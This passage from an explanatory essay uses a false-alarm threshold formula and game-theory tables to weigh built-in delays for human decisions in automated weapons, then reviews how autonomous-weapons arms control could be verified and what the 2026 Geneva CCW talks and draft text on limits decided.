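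Suppose an air-defence battery protects a base. Firing at a false alarm would kill 100 people in an aircraft, and responding late to a real attack would lead to 200 more deaths at the base. Waiting exposes half of the false alarms. If 90 of every 100 alarms are false, waiting prevents 45 wrongful attacks and saves 4,500 people, while the ten late responses lead to 2,000 more deaths. If only 50 are false, waiting saves 2,500 people but leads to 10,000 more deaths.

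The two sides are equal when

f = C ÷ (C + r × H)

For this battery, the threshold is 200 ÷ 250, or 80%, so the crew should wait if more than four in five alarms are false. If the crew has only the original radar picture, and extra time exposes one false alarm in ten, the threshold rises to about 95%. A second radar that exposed nine in ten would lower it to 69%. With *r* back at one half, if a mistaken attack could start a war and kill 1,000 people, waiting would save lives on average even if only 29% of alarms were false.

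The base's commanders can also reduce *C*. If shelters protect three-quarters of the people a late response would leave exposed, the added loss falls from 200 lives to 50. If the commanders also divide the people evenly between two sites, and an attack hits only one, the added loss falls to 25.

| Situation | False alarms | Added loss from a late response | Saved per alarm by waiting | Lost per alarm by waiting |
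|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 90% | 200 | 45 | 20 |
| Half false | 50% | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| Half false, with shelters | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Half false, with shelters and two sites | 50% | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

Spare forces work in a similar way. A radar crew can hardly risk waiting if losing their radar would leave a whole city undefended, but they can wait if a second radar nearby can take over. These measures are expensive, and spreading a force out makes it harder to supply and command. Shelters help only if people reach them in time. The base could sound its sirens automatically at every alarm and leave the decision to fire to a person, because a false siren does much less harm than a false launch. But people would learn to ignore the sirens if too many were false.

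The same rule can favour waiting even when errors are rare. Suppose one proposed strike in 100 is wrong, each wrong strike would kill 100 people, and a day's checking would catch half the errors. Checking would then save an average of half a life per proposed strike. The loss from waiting a day may be close to zero if the target is a fixed building, but it could be far more than half a life if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city.

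The hardest number to estimate is the share of alarms that are false, which can change overnight. A radar crew might see 99 false alarms for every real attack in peacetime, but only one for every real attack during a war. The crew can also misjudge this share. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight PS752 was expecting American missiles, but airliners were still taking off from Tehran. Commanders could publish different minimum waits for peace, crisis and war, but declaring a crisis would then also shorten the time for checks.

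The rule should also apply to each additional period of waiting. If consulting a second camera takes 40 seconds, the first 40 seconds of delay may expose most false alarms and the next 40 almost none. For the warship, the harm from waiting rises sharply once it no longer has time to fire back.

### What if the other side doesn't wait?

The rule treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, but the enemy is making the same choice. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each make their weapons wait for a human decision or let them fire automatically. Higher numbers are better for the country they belong to.

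| | B waits | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A automates | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both countries do best if both wait. But if A expects B to automate, A should automate too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries can end up with fast weapons even if neither wants an advantage over the other, if each fears being the only one that waits.

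With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is more than two-thirds. Shelters and spare forces help here as well. If they raise A's result when it waits and B does not from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. If they raise that result to more than 2, A should wait whatever B does, so a country can slow its own weapons without an agreement.

Rivals are less likely to accept delay if each thinks it would gain more by being the only fast one. If the 3s in the table were 5s, automating would be the better choice for each country whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both waited, but trust alone cannot keep them waiting. They would need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

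It is unclear which table better describes today's military rivalries, and governments have reasons not to reveal which one applies to them. Past agreements suggest that rivals can sometimes agree on limits that benefit both. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, base their case on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies in war still share some interests. The United States and the Soviet Union limited or removed weapons that made both sides less secure, including a whole class of missiles. But those agreements depended on ways of checking compliance that do not work well for software.

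### What a rival can check

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built equipment that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do not yet have methods that would give both sides conclusive evidence.

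A minimum wait is simpler than a neural network, but it is no easier to verify. A five-second wait may be just a number in a program, and a weapon's owner could change it to zero the day after an inspector watched the weapon wait. Even an honest government might refuse to show its code, because an enemy that knew exactly how long a weapon waited could plan an attack around it. In September 2026, Türkiye told UN delegates that their report on autonomous weapons should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

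Physical arrangements are easier to observe. Two navies could agree to keep armed uncrewed boats 50 kilometres from each other's ships. A boat travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would need 50 minutes to cover that distance, and radar would show it coming. The agreement would help much less if the boats carried missiles, which at 300 metres a second could arrive in under three minutes. Storing warheads separately would take longer to reverse, but in a crisis each side could rush to prepare its weapons before the other, which is also what critics of nuclear de-alerting fear.

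Notifications can make false alarms easier to recognise, which raises *r* in the rule above. If one navy announces that it will test 30 drones in a certain area on Tuesday morning, the other can compare the announcement with its radar picture. Suppose 70% of the battery's alarms are false and the original loss of 200 still applies. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the lives saved per alarm from 35 to 63, just above the 60 lost. But the message has to reach the crew, and Norway's 1995 notice did not. A government could also announce a test to disguise an attack, so crews would still need to track the drones.

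A hotline is useful when events unfold over hours. A phone call might have helped the American players in RAND's wargame make sense of the one-ship blockade. But China's AI had sent the ship, so the officer who answered might not have known why either. A hotline is far too slow for automatic exchanges. If reaching someone with authority takes ten minutes and two cyber defences exchange one response a second, they will have exchanged 600 before anyone speaks. The call could still stop people from adding to the damage.

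Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for AI arms control, because countries are still working out how they want to use AI in national security. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. The United States made a similar proposal at a UN meeting in September, when its delegate suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. Such exchanges might expose a dangerous misunderstanding, such as two navies using opposite procedures when drones lose contact, but they would not prove that any state's software includes a delay.

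### The November 2026 conference

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing talks on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Forty countries then wanted new law, including China, which supported limits only on the use of such weapons.

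States met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 now favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

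Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop" instead. According to Anews, government experts will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol to the convention or remain voluntary.

The disagreements were already clear at the September preparatory meeting, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

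| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | More expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges |
| China | A next step that every state can accept |
| India | More time for discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| France | Open to negotiations, but willing to compromise on the mandate |
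| South Africa | Negotiations, but only within the convention |
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, because more discussion will not settle the remaining disputes |

Russia also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war. If Russian leaders believe this, they may not see mutual delay as the best outcome, and reassurance alone would not persuade them to wait.

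The result disappointed many supporters of a treaty. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate immediately, and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Two years is short for this kind of diplomacy, but military software could change many times before the experts report.

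### Does the draft limit time, area or scale?

The draft text that the GGE on LAWS circulated in December 2025 included such limits. It said states should restrict the number, duration and geographical area of a weapon's autonomous attacks, as well as the types of targets. It also called for a defined perimeter, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and human involvement in any significant change to the mission parameters.

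The experts' 2023 report had already said that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Neither those limits nor the December draft's set a numerical maximum for time or area, and the December draft set no minimum time for a person to decide. A commander could therefore let a drone operate across a whole province for a whole day, much as under the Pentagon's directive.

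The limits were still in the draft on 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep them in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The chair revised that part of the text two days later, and delegates made further changes before adopting a final report by consensus that weekend. Reuters reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States sought more flexibility on human judgement.

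Delegates' descriptions of the final report do not make clear whether it kept the limits on time and area. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several late cuts, including references to predictability, reliability and ethics, but does not mention those limits. Italy told the September meeting that the report contained concrete measures for human control. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. France said the experts still had to work on limits to a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a drone given a five-kilometre search area might enlarge it.

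Before the final night, the chair had also removed a paragraph from the December draft that would have had states refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that it was removed because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Limits on use may prevent some attacks, but a state that already has such weapons can drop those limits faster than it could build the weapons.

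On 4 September the chair said the text's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. The attack drone with a self-targeting mode would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if the army planned to use only the operator-controlled mode. In this respect the text is usefully stricter than the Pentagon's directive, under which the army's intentions could affect whether the drone needed senior review.

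If the limits on area and duration return in the next draft, rivals could check them more easily than a five-second wait set in the other side's code, so the agreement would not depend entirely on trust. Radar can show that a drone has left an agreed zone, and a drone with a small battery cannot search all day. An observer would still learn of a violation only after it began, and would not know whether a person had approved each attack.

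States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or go through the UN General Assembly. Either route would remove the veto, and a widely supported treaty might pressure governments that stayed out. But it would not reassure a country whose main rival had refused to join, because that country could still be the only one of the two accepting the delay. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the talks between several forums, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive.
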